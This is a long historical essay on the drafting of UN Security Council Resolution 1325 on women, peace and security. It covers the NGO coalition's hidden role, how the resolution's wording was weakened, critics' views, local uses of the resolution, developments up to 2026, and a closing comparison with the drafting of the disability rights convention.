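Namibia's foreign minister chaired the open debate on 24 and 25 October. According to the UN Security Council's record, he showed members a short video on women and peace before giving the floor to Kofi Annan. More than forty speakers took part, according to UN News' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Meeting* (2000). They included Angela King, the Secretary-General's adviser on gender issues, and Noeleen Heyzer, the head of UNIFEM. Nobody from the Working Group could speak because the debate was a regular meeting in the Council chamber.

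For the NGOs, the turnout was a success in itself. A few months earlier, people had laughed when Namibia's deputy ambassador and her delegation raised the subject. In the debate, about forty governments stated a position on it, though most had no seat on the Council and could have stayed away. The alert of 2 October may have helped persuade them to take part, although nobody seems to have counted how many foreign ministries received a visit.

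The Council's fifteen members voted by show of hands on 31 October. The UN Security Council's four-page *Draft resolution* (2000) is dated the same day. The meeting lasted one minute, from 12:15 to 12:16 p.m., according to a United Nations (2000) press release. Governments had already settled the wording in negotiations that the NGOs could not attend.

### What became of the wording

The NGOs' draft would be the best evidence of how much of the resolution they wrote. Hill did not include it in the appendix to her thesis, which has the final resolution and her interview questions. She offered it to readers on request, along with the list of publications and the summary. The nearest public substitute is the set of talking points in the alert of 2 October, which Hill helped write while the draft was with Namibia. Other sources of the resolution's wording, such as the Beijing Platform and the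 8 March statement, are easier to check.

In one of the talking points, Walker and Hill wrote that civilians make up "the vast majority of those adversely affected in armed conflicts" and that combatants increasingly target them. The preamble to Resolution 1325 has almost the same sentence, with "particularly women and children" added after "civilians". Much of that sentence came from the Council itself, which had expressed the same concern in very similar terms in Resolution 1265, on the protection of civilians, in September 1999. The NGOs were reusing the Council's own language, as the compendium was meant to help them do.

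The central sentence on participation goes back to the Beijing Platform, in which governments had called for "equal access and full participation of women in power structures" and for women's full involvement in all efforts to prevent and resolve conflicts. The Council's members repeated this on 8 March 2000, in a passage that the NGO Working Group on Women, Peace and Security's *Security Council Resolution 1325* (2001) reprints. In Resolution 1325 the Council stressed women's "equal participation and full involvement in all efforts" for peace and security. It kept most of the earlier sentence but left out "power structures". It added that women needed a larger role in decisions about preventing and resolving conflict, a milder demand that partly overlaps with the omitted one.

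A smaller change shows how a diplomat can make a complaint acceptable. In another talking point, Walker and Hill wrote of an "urgent need" for the world to recognise and use women's role in preventing conflicts and building peace. In the preamble, the Council is "reaffirming the important role of women" in the same activities. This wording keeps the idea but no longer implies that anyone had neglected that role.

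Both the 8 March statement and the talking points said that whole communities suffer in war but women and girls are "particularly affected". Resolution 1325 omits that sentence. It mentions women together with children as a large part of the civilians affected, which is close to the older language the coalition had set out to change.

The preamble also cites the Windhoek documents, and its eleven paragraphs (Hill counts ten) contain little that would have been new to a government that had read the compendium. The losses are easier to see in the operative paragraphs, which set out what the Council wants done. The following table compares the operative paragraphs with the campaigners' public demands, the Windhoek participants' recommendations and one clause from an early draft.

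| Proposal | Resolution 1325 |
| --- | --- |
| Equal representation of women in all peace processes (Piza-Lopez) | "Increased representation" of women at all decision-making levels (paragraph 1) |
| A place for women's groups in peace negotiations (NGO Working Group) | Negotiators should "adopt a gender perspective" and involve women in carrying out peace agreements (paragraph 8) |
| More women in senior UN posts in conflict areas (NGO Working Group) | The Secretary-General should appoint more women as special representatives and envoys (paragraph 3) |
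| A gender affairs unit with money and staff in every peacekeeping mission (Windhoek) | A "gender component" in field operations, "where appropriate" (paragraph 5) |
| Training for peacekeepers (NGO Working Group) | UN guidelines and materials, which governments may use in their own training (paragraph 6) |
| Disciplinary measures against abusive peacekeepers (the Somali speaker) | Nothing |
| A panel on how to implement the resolution (early draft) | A study and a report by the Secretary-General, with no deadline (paragraph 16) |

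The first demand in the table comes from a statement to journalists after the Arria-formula meeting. Piza-Lopez (2000), in *Statement to the Press Prior to the Adoption of Security Council Resolution*, said that the NGOs had asked the Council that morning to ensure equal representation. The resolution uses "equal" only in the preamble, where it describes a principle. In the first operative paragraph, where the Council tells governments what to do, the word is "increased", and a government could satisfy that by sending one woman where it had previously sent none.

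The weaker provision on peace negotiations was probably the more serious loss. The coalition wanted women's groups to take part in the talks. In paragraph 8 the Council instead calls on those already negotiating to consider women's needs, support local women's peace initiatives and involve women in all the bodies that implement an agreement. The last of these is quite strong, but it takes effect after the negotiators have settled the terms. The Council expresses willingness to consult women's groups only in paragraph 15, which concerns its own members' visits to conflict areas.

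Hill quotes only one operative clause from an early draft, the one on a panel. It would have asked the Secretary-General to set up a panel, working with UN agencies and departments, "to look at ways and means of implementing this resolution". She does not say whether the NGOs or Namibia wrote the clause, though it fits what the NGOs wanted. The final text "invites" the Secretary-General to study women and armed conflict and report the results. A study can be useful, but the people who write it are not responsible for continuing to check whether anyone does what the Council asked.

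The Council weakened other requests, but on paper it largely met Piza-Lopez's call for an end to the culture of impunity. It emphasised that all states have a responsibility to prosecute war crimes, including sexual violence against women and girls. It also said that amnesties should exclude these crimes, but added the qualifier "where feasible". Only four months earlier, at the Beijing review, some governments had resisted treating rape as a war crime.

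The resolution also covers mine clearance, sanctions and HIV/AIDS training. None of these appears in the talking points of 2 October, the press release of 17 October or Piza-Lopez's statement. They may still have been in the NGOs' draft, since it covered far more than a page of talking points could. But they may equally have come from the experts Namibia consulted or from other Council members.

### Who wrote Resolution 1325?

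The people involved have described the resolution's origins differently. In the text, the Council names only governmental and UN documents as its sources. In its press release on the vote, the United Nations linked the resolution to the previous week's open debate and singled out Angela King's speech. In the United Nations' *How Namibia helped birth UN Resolution 1325 on women, peace and security* (2020), Selma Ashipala-Musavyi, Namibia's deputy ambassador, gave the main credit to "our insistence", followed by the push from civil society and allied states. Three days after the vote, Walker (2000), in *Unprecedented UN Resolution on Women, Peace and Security*, told women's groups that five NGOs and UNIFEM had joined to draft the resolution and that Namibia had welcomed their initiative.

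The NGOs' supporters do not fully agree on how much the NGOs contributed either. Hill calls the language of the preamble "virtually identical" to the coalition's draft. Cohn writes that the NGOs did all the groundwork, including the initial drafting, and that the adopted text still contained "some of the language" from their version. The feminist researcher and peace activist Cynthia Cockburn makes the largest claim. In *Snagged on the Contradiction* (2012), she writes that the groundwork, diplomacy, lobbying, and "drafting and redrafting" were almost entirely the work of civil society.

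Hill's and Cohn's accounts are compatible. If the preamble came through nearly intact and the operative paragraphs changed a good deal, then "some of the language" fairly describes the whole resolution. Hill's claim about the preamble is also plausible because such preambles consist largely of references to earlier documents, and the NGOs had just compiled the relevant ones. But this also makes the preamble weaker evidence of NGO influence than it seems. Two drafters working separately from the same 45 documents would have produced similar preambles, and a government concedes little by repeating what it has already signed.

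Cockburn's claim about "redrafting" goes too far. By Hill's own account, Namibia edited the text and consulted widely before using parts of it, and governments had the final say over the content. This is why Hill warns against overestimating the NGOs' power. The loose network Cockburn describes also complicates her claim, because it included women in governments, UN departments and universities. Some of the drafters may have been women with official jobs, who could be counted with either the NGOs or the officials.

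It is also unclear who had the idea. Hill writes that the NGOs started the process, whereas Naraghi-Anderlini remembered asking Namibia to broaden a resolution it was already seeking. They could both be right, since the coalition's campaign and Namibia's efforts to follow up the Windhoek seminar had different origins and could easily have merged over the summer. Each side may later have remembered the other as the one that joined.

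Most of the evidence for the NGOs' draft traces back to Hill. Cohn acknowledges her help, Cockburn says she did much of the legwork, and Walker had written the October alert with her. But Walker's notice appeared within days of the vote, when any diplomat involved could have contradicted it, and the Namibian account is consistent with it. It is reasonable to accept that the coalition wrote the first full draft, that it wrote or compiled much of the preamble, and that governments cut the operative part back to what they could all support.

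### UNIFEM's part

UNIFEM's role is the hardest to determine. Walker's notice names it as a co-drafter, but Cohn lists it among the actors who "eventually" became very important and says that women's advocates inside the UN had discouraged the NGOs at first.

These accounts conflict only if "draft" means the first draft. Muna and Watson's article in Forced Migration Review supports a later but substantial role for UNIFEM. They write that the Working Group worked closely with UNIFEM, Namibia's mission and the UN Division for the Advancement of Women to get the open debate onto the Council's programme. They describe the resolution as the product of a broad coalition of civil society, UN and government actors. Hill does not mention UNIFEM when she describes how the NGOs supplied Namibia with language, but she says Namibia consulted experts afterwards, and UNIFEM would have been an obvious one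 to ask.

UNIFEM's support was quite open by the time of the debate. Heyzer (2000), in *Security Council's Open Debate on Women and Peace and Security*, congratulated Namibia on behalf of UNIFEM and "women worldwide". The United Nations' *Stronger Decision-Making Role for Women in Peace Processes* (2000) records that one speaker in the debate commended UNIFEM for drawing attention to women's part in ending conflicts. UNIFEM's director could help the campaign by addressing the Council in its own chamber, which no NGO was allowed to do.

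The resolution also mentions UNIFEM, the UN women's fund. In paragraph 7 the Council urges governments to increase their voluntary support for training on gender, including training by UNIFEM, the UN children's fund and the UN refugee agency. It would be natural for UNIFEM to suggest this, but a friendly government or an NGO could just as well have put in all three names.

The NGOs probably wrote the first draft without much help from UNIFEM, which then worked with them and with Namibia on the text and the debate during the late summer or autumn. Walker had good reason to present this as a joint effort three days after the victory, since the NGOs needed UNIFEM to help put the resolution into practice. Cohn heard the story later from activists who remembered the discouragement. Some of the NGOs' leaders had by then taken jobs at UNIFEM, so a general grudge against the fund is unlikely to explain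 what they told her. How much of the resolution's wording came from UNIFEM is unknown.

### Why the NGOs hid their role

Hill writes that the NGOs deliberately played down some of their work. In her view, it was vital that Namibia did not appear to be following NGOs, and a debate or resolution would have been much less likely if the NGOs' dealings with delegates had become public. The permanent members had only recently begun to tolerate NGOs at informal meetings, and some Council members already thought the subject belonged elsewhere. An NGO's name on the text would have given those members an easy reason to refuse it without arguing against women's equality.

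The NGOs kept quiet about the draft and the private meetings, but they were open about wanting a resolution. In the alert of 2 October, Walker and Hill wrote that a coalition of NGOs had been lobbying for the debate, and offered information about the materials it was preparing for Council delegations. The press release of 17 October listed the coalition's recommendations and said the debate could lead to a resolution. Neither mentioned that the NGOs had written one. They also became more open once it was safe. The debate already had a date when they issued the alert, and Walker announced the joint drafting only after the vote.

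It is impossible to say whether openness about the wording's source would have sunk the resolution. Some diplomats must have guessed the source, since the same people had been bringing them books, summaries and lists of agreed language. But nobody had to acknowledge it, and that was probably what mattered. The Council's practice helped, because its drafts in 2000 usually circulated without an author's name.

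Because the NGOs worked discreetly, their influence is now hard to measure. Hill quotes Rebecca Johnson, who studied the nuclear test ban treaty negotiations, as saying that governments may want to play down outsiders' influence to discourage others from trying, while other people may have political reasons to inflate it. A campaign that hides its work and later claims credit has to rely on people trusting its own records.

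The coalition's manner with diplomats served the same purpose. Cohn writes that its members consciously presented themselves as "helpers" to the Council instead of adversaries. Otto's *Contesting Feminism's Institutional Doubles* describes this as an ambitious new strategy for feminist peace activists, who would engage with the military and diplomatic establishment from within. Nearly everything the coalition offered saved delegations work. It provided speaking points, research summaries, precedents for each proposal and a resolution in the right format, and it asked for no public credit.

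An NGO that helps the Council with a draft has to remain useful to it, and this affects what the NGO includes. According to Cockburn, people close to the UN system advised the women that the Council would never accept a sharp critique of militarism, so the women left it out of their own draft. They did raise militarism at the Arria-formula meeting, where no one had to vote on it.

Keeping the NGOs' authorship quiet also limited who could comment on the draft resolution. The coalition planned to circulate its joint statement for the Arria-formula meeting widely, so that other NGOs could suggest changes and sign it. It could hardly have circulated the draft resolution as widely without revealing who wrote it. Women's groups in war zones therefore had a chance to comment on the statement, but probably very few of them saw the draft resolution.

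## 2001 to 2026: what the resolution changed and what its drafters gave up

According to Cockburn, the coalition left militarism out of its draft because people close to the UN had warned that the Council would never accept it. Carol Cohn, who did fieldwork among the NGOs and UN offices that promoted the resolution after the vote, found another reason in interviews and archives: some of the NGOs had not wanted to raise militarism in the first place.

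### "Too political"

All members of the NGO Working Group cared about what happened to women in war, but most did not define themselves as anti-war or feminist. By Cohn's count, only two, the Hague Appeal and the Women's International League, explicitly opposed war and militarism, and only the League also called itself feminist.

The human rights and humanitarian groups, such as Amnesty and the Women's Commission, described themselves as "not political", a phrase that puzzled Cohn for a long time. They talked about the harm war did to women and women's exclusion from peace talks, but some of them objected to almost any analysis of the causes. The League wanted to discuss the international arms trade, militarism, and how militarism depends on ideas of manhood. Its partners considered this "too political". Amnesty left the Working Group over the issue and returned three years later. It probably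 left after the vote, because it was still on the lists of members that appeared soon after the resolution.

Cohn mainly objects that the Council never had to refuse to address these subjects. She grants that diplomats might also have found them too political, but thinks the coalition's self-censorship ruled out even discussing them with the diplomats. This goes a little too far, because the Working Group called militarism a root cause of war in its statement at the Arria-formula meeting. But Council members seem never to have received a proposed sentence on militarism to accept or strike out.

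She gives two examples of what the coalition lost by avoiding causes. Campaigners can get rape recognised as a war crime and hope that this deters soldiers. But if they can't discuss why an attack on a woman counts as a blow to the honour of her husband and community, they can't address the reason armed groups use rape as a weapon. Similarly, the UN can forbid peacekeepers to "fraternise" with local women, but this does nothing about the poverty that makes the women easy to exploit.

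The coalition's silence probably did little to weaken the resolution itself. Any of the Council's five permanent members could have vetoed a bolder text, and Cohn herself writes that 80% of the profits of the global arms trade go to those five countries.

It may have done more harm later. Cora Weiss, who directed the Hague Appeal, had protested at an early meeting that "we are not just trying to make war safe for women". Some campaigners eventually added "prevention" to the agenda's original aims of protection and participation. In 2004 they tried to bring a narrow version of it, mostly about early warning of conflicts, before the UN's Commission on the Status of Women. Women in the UN system and in government delegations told them to be realistic and keep to peace talks and post-war elections. Sweden got a passage on prevention into the final document anyway, which suggests that the idea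 had a better chance than these women thought.

### Who was speaking for whom

Sheri Gibbings studied the same coalition for a 2004 master's thesis in anthropology and judged it more harshly. As Hill summarises it, Gibbings thought the Working Group had power because its paid professionals worked close to decision-makers in New York. She thought they had adopted ideas of women and security that suited the Council, rather than those of the wider body of women's organisations they claimed to represent. Gibbings accepted that well-placed NGOs could do some good, but thought they could also help a conservative institution stay as it was.

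Cohn similarly noticed that the Working Group's members had more status at the UN and closer friendships with officials and diplomats after the vote. She thought this made them less willing to do anything those insiders advised against.

She was also uneasy about how the campaigners argued. They had found that governments responded better to the claim that women were an "untapped resource" for peace than to the claim that women had a right to take part. But a government persuaded by usefulness can drop a woman who turns out not to be useful, or not to be especially peaceful. Some women in war zones, however, told Cohn that they "couldn't care less" which argument got them included. Her objection is sound in theory, but these women had the most at stake, and it is difficult to tell them they were wrong.

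Laura Shepherd, a scholar of international relations, uses documents in *Power and Authority in the Production of United Nations Security Council Resolution* to contrast the Security Council's account of how the resolution was written with the NGO Working Group's. Each institution claimed authority over the text. Shepherd argues more broadly that theories of international institutions take a particular arrangement of authority for granted and help keep it in place, when scholars could challenge it.

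The dispute over authorship was between two institutions in New York. Nobody claimed that women in Sierra Leone or Burundi had written the resolution. Both sides said they had acted on behalf of such women.

Shepherd has also argued that the resolution's ideas of security and gendered violence meant it was bound to fail in practice. Sam Cook, who lobbied at the UN for the League before becoming an academic, doubts that better ideas would have helped. Cook suspects that people in such campaigns often have the right concepts but can't get them adopted or keep them in use (*The 'woman-in-conflict' at the UN Security Council*, 2016). The Working Group's history supports Cook, because the League had its analysis of militarism ready but its partners would not use it.

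The critics' evidence has different limits. Shepherd compares published accounts, which can show what each institution claimed and whom it left out, but not who drafted a paragraph or whether different wording would have led to different policies. Cohn and Gibbings interviewed NGO staff and could learn things the coalition had no reason to publish, such as why Amnesty left. But the staff could not tell them what the ambassadors would have accepted, because the NGOs had hardly tested the ambassadors on the most sensitive points.

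### The campaigners' replies

When asked about representation, Sanam Naraghi-Anderlini points to International Alert's consultation with more than 100 NGOs. She told IPI Global Observatory in 2025 that the consultation made her feel she spoke for "a global movement" and not for a few organisations. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the coalition invented its demands in New York. Women from Rwanda, Bosnia, Northern Ireland and elsewhere had asked for protection and participation at the Beijing conference, five years before the vote.

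It is a weaker answer to Gibbings, who asked about the demands the coalition dropped. There is no sign that anyone went back to the hundred NGOs to ask whether they would give up addressing the causes of war in exchange for a resolution. Naraghi-Anderlini also said that the campaign was always about preventing wars, never about making war safe for women. That may well have been her intention. Her memories are good evidence of her motives and of whom she met, but they can't establish that the people she consulted would have approved of the result.

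Hill concedes more in her 2005 thesis, which lists the conditions under which NGOs succeed with governments. One that she calls "negative" is their readiness to accept the limits governments impose, "in a calculation that policy gains made will be worth the political sacrifice". Her account deserves some weight because she ran the League's New York office, and the League gave up more than any other member. She obviously had a stake in believing the bargain was worth it, but she still acknowledges the sacrifice.

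But on Cohn's evidence, the League's partners set some of the limits before any diplomat did. The people who made the calculation were professional advocates, and most of them would not have to live with the consequences in a war zone.

### Weak verbs and a missing date

The benefits depended on what governments and the UN would do with the text, and the Council left them a lot of freedom. In the operative paragraphs it "urges" governments to increase women's representation, "encourages" the Secretary-General to carry out his existing plans, "calls on" negotiators to adopt a gender perspective and "expresses its willingness" to do so itself in peacekeeping. It "decides" only, in the last paragraph, to "remain actively seized of the matter", a stock phrase the Council uses to keep a subject open. Parties to a war already had obligations under humanitarian law, but the resolution did not require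 governments to send women to peace talks.

The resolution also set no date for the Secretary-General to report back. Cohn explains that a date would have automatically made women, peace and security a regular item on the Council's agenda. The campaigners relied on the anniversary instead, organising panels every October and pressing for a Council meeting. They did this well enough that people around the UN knew 1325 as the only resolution with an annual anniversary. But how the anniversary is marked depends a good deal on who holds the Council presidency that month. In 2015 Spain moved the fifteenth-anniversary debate by ten days, with a month's notice, so that its prime minister could chair it. Cook describes NGOs scrambling to change flights and visas for the women due to speak.

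The Secretary-General produced the study the Council had invited, with 76 recommendations. Elisabeth Rehn, who had led a drafting group at Windhoek, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, the future president of Liberia, added 64 more in a separate assessment. In 2002 the Council indicated that it would consider the recommendations, but Hill reports that by 2005 it had not formally done so.

She compares this with the Council's work on children and armed conflict, which the coalition had used as a precedent. By the end of July 2005, the Council had adopted six resolutions on children. The latest, Resolution 1612, set up a system for monitoring and reporting crimes against them. The Council had adopted only one resolution on women, Resolution 1325, and three presidential statements, which Hill considers less authoritative.

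The theme of children started about fourteen months earlier, but that hardly explains the difference. Naraghi-Anderlini blames the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which governments put their money and attention into counterterrorism. That must have hurt the work on women, but the Council kept adopting resolutions on children through the same years. A likelier explanation is that governments can protect children without giving up power, whereas women were asking for seats at the negotiating table.

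The resolution prompted much more activity outside the Council chamber. Canada brought together 23 countries as "Friends of Women, Peace and Security" to monitor it, and the UN departments for disarmament, humanitarian affairs and peacekeeping linked new gender plans to it. In 2001 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, cabled every American ambassador about it, with suggestions for including women leaders in security matters. The NGOs issued yearly progress reports, with titles such as *One Year On* and *Two Years On*, to hold governments to what they had said in October 2000. Hill describes these reports as another use of rhetorical entrapment.

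Cohn saw a "phenomenal success" in changing how the Council talked, but tiny progress in changing what the UN and its members did. At the October 2003 debate she listened to one male ambassador after another declare that peace was impossible without women's equality, and concluded that "they don't mean it". She was inferring their sincerity, but Hill had counted the people who sat at the Council's table between 1992 and 2002, and only 2.7% were women.

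### How women in war zones used the text

The coalition had written its draft to change how the UN worked, and most of the resolution's paragraphs are addressed to governments or UN officials. Cohn collected examples of women's groups in several countries using the resolution for their own purposes.

Women in the Democratic Republic of the Congo heard about the resolution from UNIFEM and wrote to their government that, as a signatory, it now had to put the resolution into practice. Strictly speaking this was wrong, since Council resolutions have no signatories and Congo was not a member of the Council in 2000, but it was still a useful argument to make to the government. The women also lobbied the head of the UN peacekeeping mission, which had arrived without anyone responsible for gender issues. They could cite the resolution's request for a "gender component", even though that request was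 heavily qualified. The mission got a gender adviser in March 2002, who worked with the women on translating the resolution into the country's four official languages.

In Kosovo, women translated the resolution twice, first into local languages and then out of what they called "UN language" into words people would understand. They made about twenty television programmes explaining it, with money from the UN and help from an Italian women's group. They also held discussions in Macedonia and Albania and built a network across the region.

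The Committees of Soldiers' Mothers in Russia campaigned for military reform. One activist told Cohn that they took the resolution to meetings with political and military leaders. The activist thought the leaders felt obliged to listen because they were worried about Russia's international legitimacy at the time. This kind of pressure works only on a government that cares what other governments think of it.

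Most of these success stories come from the people who succeeded, and Cohn does not count the groups that tried the same thing and failed. The UN might have appointed a gender adviser in Congo even without the women's lobbying. Still, the examples support Hill's calculation. A text that said more about the causes of war might never have been adopted, and women's groups would then have had no resolution to take to a meeting with a general.

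However, local women did not always get to decide what the resolution was for. In *Lost boomerangs, the rebound effect and transnational advocacy networks*, Martin de Almagro (2018) studied the campaigns to implement it in Burundi and Liberia, using fieldwork from 2012 and 2013. Political scientists call it a "boomerang" when local activists who can't persuade their own government get foreign allies to press it. Martin de Almagro adds a "rebound", when the foreign allies do not recognise what the activists want as part of the cause, so the demand comes back unanswered.

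In Liberia, women's organisations used the resolution to campaign against sexual and gender-based violence, and the international network called the campaign a success. Women's organisations in Burundi wanted to use it to argue for the right to inherit land. They disagreed with the international organisations about whether the resolution was meant for that, and both sides came to call the Burundian campaign a failure. In both countries, the resulting policy was quotas for women in government and the security forces, and local activists said their original intentions had been lost.

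Inheriting land is presumably the main issue for a widow who returns after a war and can't legally claim her family's farm, though it may look remote from peace and security to someone in New York. Gibbings had described advocates in New York fitting their ideas to the Council's, and Burundian women faced the same pressure to fit theirs to the advocates'. *Everyone wants a peace* (True and Wiener 2019) treats arguments over the agenda's meaning as part of what shapes it, and women in different countries probably want different things from one resolution. But the two sides of the argument in Burundi had very different amounts of money and access.

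Governments have used the text for their own purposes too. Basu (2025), in *1325 at 25*, recalls a conversation published in 2004 in which Cohn called the resolution an important tool for anyone seeking women's empowerment and lasting peace, and Gibbings called it a tool for justifying military occupation in the name of "liberating" women. Basu thinks the following years proved both right. Naraghi-Anderlini says much the same about the invasion of Afghanistan, which its supporters presented as a liberation of Afghan women.

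### Speakers in the Council chamber

No NGO could speak at the Council's debate in October 2000. Since 2004, a civil society speaker has addressed every annual debate on women, peace and security. Accounts differ on whether the 2004 speech was the first by an NGO in the Council chamber. Hill calls it the second, after one by Pierre Sané of Amnesty. She may be thinking of his 1997 meeting with the Council, but that was an informal Arria-formula meeting. If that is the one she means, the 2004 speech was the first.

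The Council invites these speakers under rule 39 of its procedure, which allows it to hear from people it considers competent to supply information or other assistance. It consults them, but they have no part in drafting or voting.

The NGO Working Group on Women, Peace and Security usually chooses these speakers, a role that its *Peacebuilders* says it is "privileged to be entrusted with". Cook looked at 18 speakers up to 2015 and found that the group had arranged all but three of their appearances, and had often paid for them. In ten of the speeches, the speaker began by saying that she spoke on behalf of the Working Group, and only then mentioned her own organisation.

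The group also helps write the speeches. Cook had a small part in this and confirmed it with later members. Each NGO in the group wants its own subject included, and a woman new to the UN may not feel confident enough to object. Cook found that speakers in 2004 to 2006 talked almost entirely about their own countries' crises, while later speakers spent more time on UN matters, such as the appointment of a new envoy. The speeches in 2015 were again more specific and more openly political.

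The group also gives speakers practical help. The UN confuses first-time visitors, and the group introduces speakers to diplomats who can help them at home. For the fifth anniversary in 2005, it gave women from several conflicts two days of workshops and media training before some of them spoke at an Arria-formula meeting. A message from New York on openDemocracy mentions how hard it was to fit everything they wanted to say into ten minutes. A government once added its own speaker at the last minute, and Cook says the woman noticeably lacked this support.

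The speaker needs a US visa, and because travel money is short, the organisers look first for someone already in the United States. She must also speak a UN language, preferably English, and know how the institution works. This narrows the choice, and many speakers have been lawyers, heads of national NGOs or former officials. Cook calls them elite women, which is fair, though they shouldn't be blamed for it.

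The Council's members also have to agree to the invitation. Gibbings reported that in 2003 members considered a speaker from Iraq too controversial. Cook found that the NGOs seldom insist on an unwelcome speaker, because they could lose trust and future access. Cohn found that the NGOs censored themselves during the drafting in 2000, and this self-censorship later became a routine part of choosing speakers.

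Access has since spread from the annual debate to meetings on particular countries. In 2018, for example, Suzan Aref briefed the Council on Iraq. The NGO Working Group on Women, Peace and Security says in *UN Security Council Briefing on Iraq by Suzan Aref* that it facilitated her statement but that she did not speak on its behalf. That made the arrangement somewhat more independent than the one Cook described.

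Briefings by women from civil society remain very uneven across countries. *Statement by Ms. Kaavya Asoka* (Asoka, 2026) gives figures that the Working Group compiled from Council records. The Council held more than 130 public meetings on Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and heard six briefings by Ukrainian women from civil society. Only one Iranian woman from civil society has ever briefed the Council, and no Lebanese woman from civil society has done so at a meeting on the Middle East.

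Speaking in public can be dangerous for women who already have enemies at home. Yanar Mohammed, an Iraqi feminist, addressed the Council in October 2015 and asked what Iraq would have looked like if it had promoted a political process that included women. In early 2026, unidentified attackers killed her at her home in Baghdad. She had lived under threat for decades because of her work, and there is no evidence that she was killed because of her speech in New York. Kaavya Asoka, who leads the Working Group, asked the Council to enforce zero tolerance of reprisals against women who cooperate with it, and not to use danger as a reason to exclude women.

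### Later resolutions, national plans and the 2015 Global Study

The Council adopted its second resolution on women, peace and security in June 2008, nearly eight years after the first, and had adopted ten by the end of 2019. Hill had expected later resolutions to become more specific, as they usually do, and eventually they did. The secretariat also started to measure results. According to WILPF's *Security Council Open Debate on Women, Peace and Security*, the Secretary-General's annual report included data on a set of global indicators for the first time in 2011.

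Several of the later resolutions deal mainly with sexual violence in war. Cook reports that many feminists regret this focus because it revives the image of women as victims who need foreign protection, which the coalition had worked hard to change. The focus is unsurprising given the Council's record on children, since protection was always easier to agree on. But a woman who has survived rape in war might reasonably see these resolutions as the most useful of the ten.

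National action plans became the main way for governments to show that they were carrying out the resolution. In a typical plan, a government sets out what its ministries will do, with targets and measures of progress. In 2004, Hill knew of four governments that said they were preparing one. Naraghi-Anderlini says more than 100 countries had plans by 2025, but she thinks many are "just documents" without budgets, political will or anyone to answer for the results. She would like governments to treat the subject as they treat arms control, with reporting, checks on compliance and consequences.

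In 2013 the Council invited the Secretary-General to commission a full review for the fifteenth anniversary. Radhika Coomaraswamy, a Sri Lankan lawyer who had been the UN's envoy for children and armed conflict, led this Global Study, which came out in October 2015. It counted 54 countries with action plans and found that many of the plans had no dedicated money. It also cited a survey of 31 major peace processes between 1992 and 2011, in which women made up 9% of the negotiators. The Global Study returned to the subject that the coalition had left out of its draft, recommending that governments put preventing conflict before using force and warning against letting the agenda become a way of making wars more acceptable.

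The anniversary debate that month was the largest open debate the Council had held on any subject, with 112 governments asking to speak. One of the three civil society speakers was Julienne Lusenge from Congo, who had first addressed the Council in 2008. She said she had "thought long and hard" about whether it was worth coming back.

### The twenty-fifth anniversary and the debate of June 2026

Before each annual debate, the NGOs send recommendations to all UN member states, and governments often repeat some of them in their speeches. The letter for the twenty-fifth anniversary in 2025 had 661 signatories. The coalition that drafted the resolution had about half a dozen members, so its support had clearly grown, although the signatories did not necessarily help write the letter.

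Women's place in peace negotiations had improved much less. In 2024, women made up 7% of negotiators and 14% of mediators in peace processes worldwide, according to UN figures that Asoka cites. The 7% is not strictly comparable with the earlier 9%, which came from a sample of major processes, but it gives no sign of progress on one of the coalition's main demands.

The figure was 18% in processes that the UN led or supported. This suggests that the agenda has had some effect where the UN has influence, although these processes may differ in other ways. But the UN led or co-led only four of the 65 peace processes active in 2024.

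In 2025 only 46% of the Council's decisions mentioned women, peace and security, the lowest share since 2009. Asoka told the Council in June 2026 that members had repeatedly contested established language on women's rights and removed it from decisions. Agreed language was the coalition's best tool in 2000, but it has little effect on a government that no longer minds breaking its commitments.

Asoka made these points at an open debate on 17 June 2026. Her coalition had just surveyed women's rights activists from ten countries, including Afghanistan, Haiti, Sudan and Yemen, about what kept them out of decisions. Their answers included militarisation, sexual violence, lack of money, and retaliation against women in public life. She said women had been telling the Council the same things for 25 years.

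Congo was one of her examples. Women there had used the resolution to get a gender adviser into a peacekeeping mission, but they still couldn't use it to get into peace negotiations. In 2015 Lusenge had told the Council that when women in North Kivu asked to join talks between the government and the M23 rebels, they were told that the conflict had only two parties and they would have to belong to one of them. In 2026 the government and the M23 were fighting again. According to the Working Group, women from Congolese civil society had had no role in any of the agreements on that conflict since 2025.

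Asoka asked for quotas so that women would make up half of decision-makers at every level, and said that no government should support a peace process without women. She also accused several Council members of violating the UN Charter, which was blunter than the diplomatic tone Cook had found in most earlier speeches. She told governments to stop transferring arms where there was a substantial risk they would be used for serious gender-based violence or war crimes.

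Some of the coalition's founders had thought the arms trade too political to mention. By 2026 the Working Group could raise it in the Council chamber and cite the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, in which governments agreed to consider the risk of gender-based violence before exporting weapons. Civil society speakers had called for that treaty in some of their earlier speeches to the Council.

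## 2002 to 2010: two cases in which affected groups were given seats as drafters

The NGOs behind Resolution 1325 gave their draft to Namibia, and governments then cut it in meetings that the NGOs could not attend. Over the next ten years, two international bodies instead gave outsiders seats in the groups that did the drafting. A UN committee did so for a treaty on the rights of disabled people, and ISO did so for a standard on social responsibility.

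### Twelve seats out of forty

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. An Ad Hoc Committee of UN members negotiated it between 2002 and 2006. At the committee's two-week second session, in June 2003, governments took only three days to agree that they wanted a convention. They spent the rest of it setting up a working group to write a first draft, according to *UN Disability Convention Topics at a Glance History of the Process* by the National Council on Disability, a federal agency that advises the US government.

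A daily summary of the session, posted on the Japanese disability website DINF, records that one delegation supported a group open to all member states. NGOs would have been heavily outnumbered in such a group. The disability organisations, which lobbied together as a caucus, wanted seats of their own and repeated the slogan "nothing about us without us" in every public statement. The slogan was hard for a government to oppose in a meeting about disabled people's rights.

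The committee gave seats to 27 governments, 12 NGOs and the South African Human Rights Commission, which represented national human rights institutions. The United Nations report on the group's work lists all forty as members. The NGOs included the World Blind Union, the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Network of Users and Survivors of Psychiatry, which meant that many of the people the treaty was about were represented by their own organisations. Women in war zones had no comparable representation in 2000, when professional advocates in New York did the drafting.

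The working group met from 5 to 16 January 2004 and held 20 formal meetings. Landmine Survivors Network's *Working Group Daily Summary* (2004) reports that the Ad Hoc Committee's chair, Luis Gallegos of Ecuador, opened the session by speaking of the NGOs' responsibility to guide the process. The network was a member of the group and could still publish notes on the proceedings, whereas the 1325 coalition had feared that publicity about its dealings with delegates would ruin its chances.

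The group started with drafts or proposals from China, India, Mexico, Venezuela, the European Union, the chair and several disability organisations. Its job was to narrow down the options and prepare a text for the full committee to negotiate. Its members could not make final decisions, and government delegations made clear that they wanted to discuss many points again.

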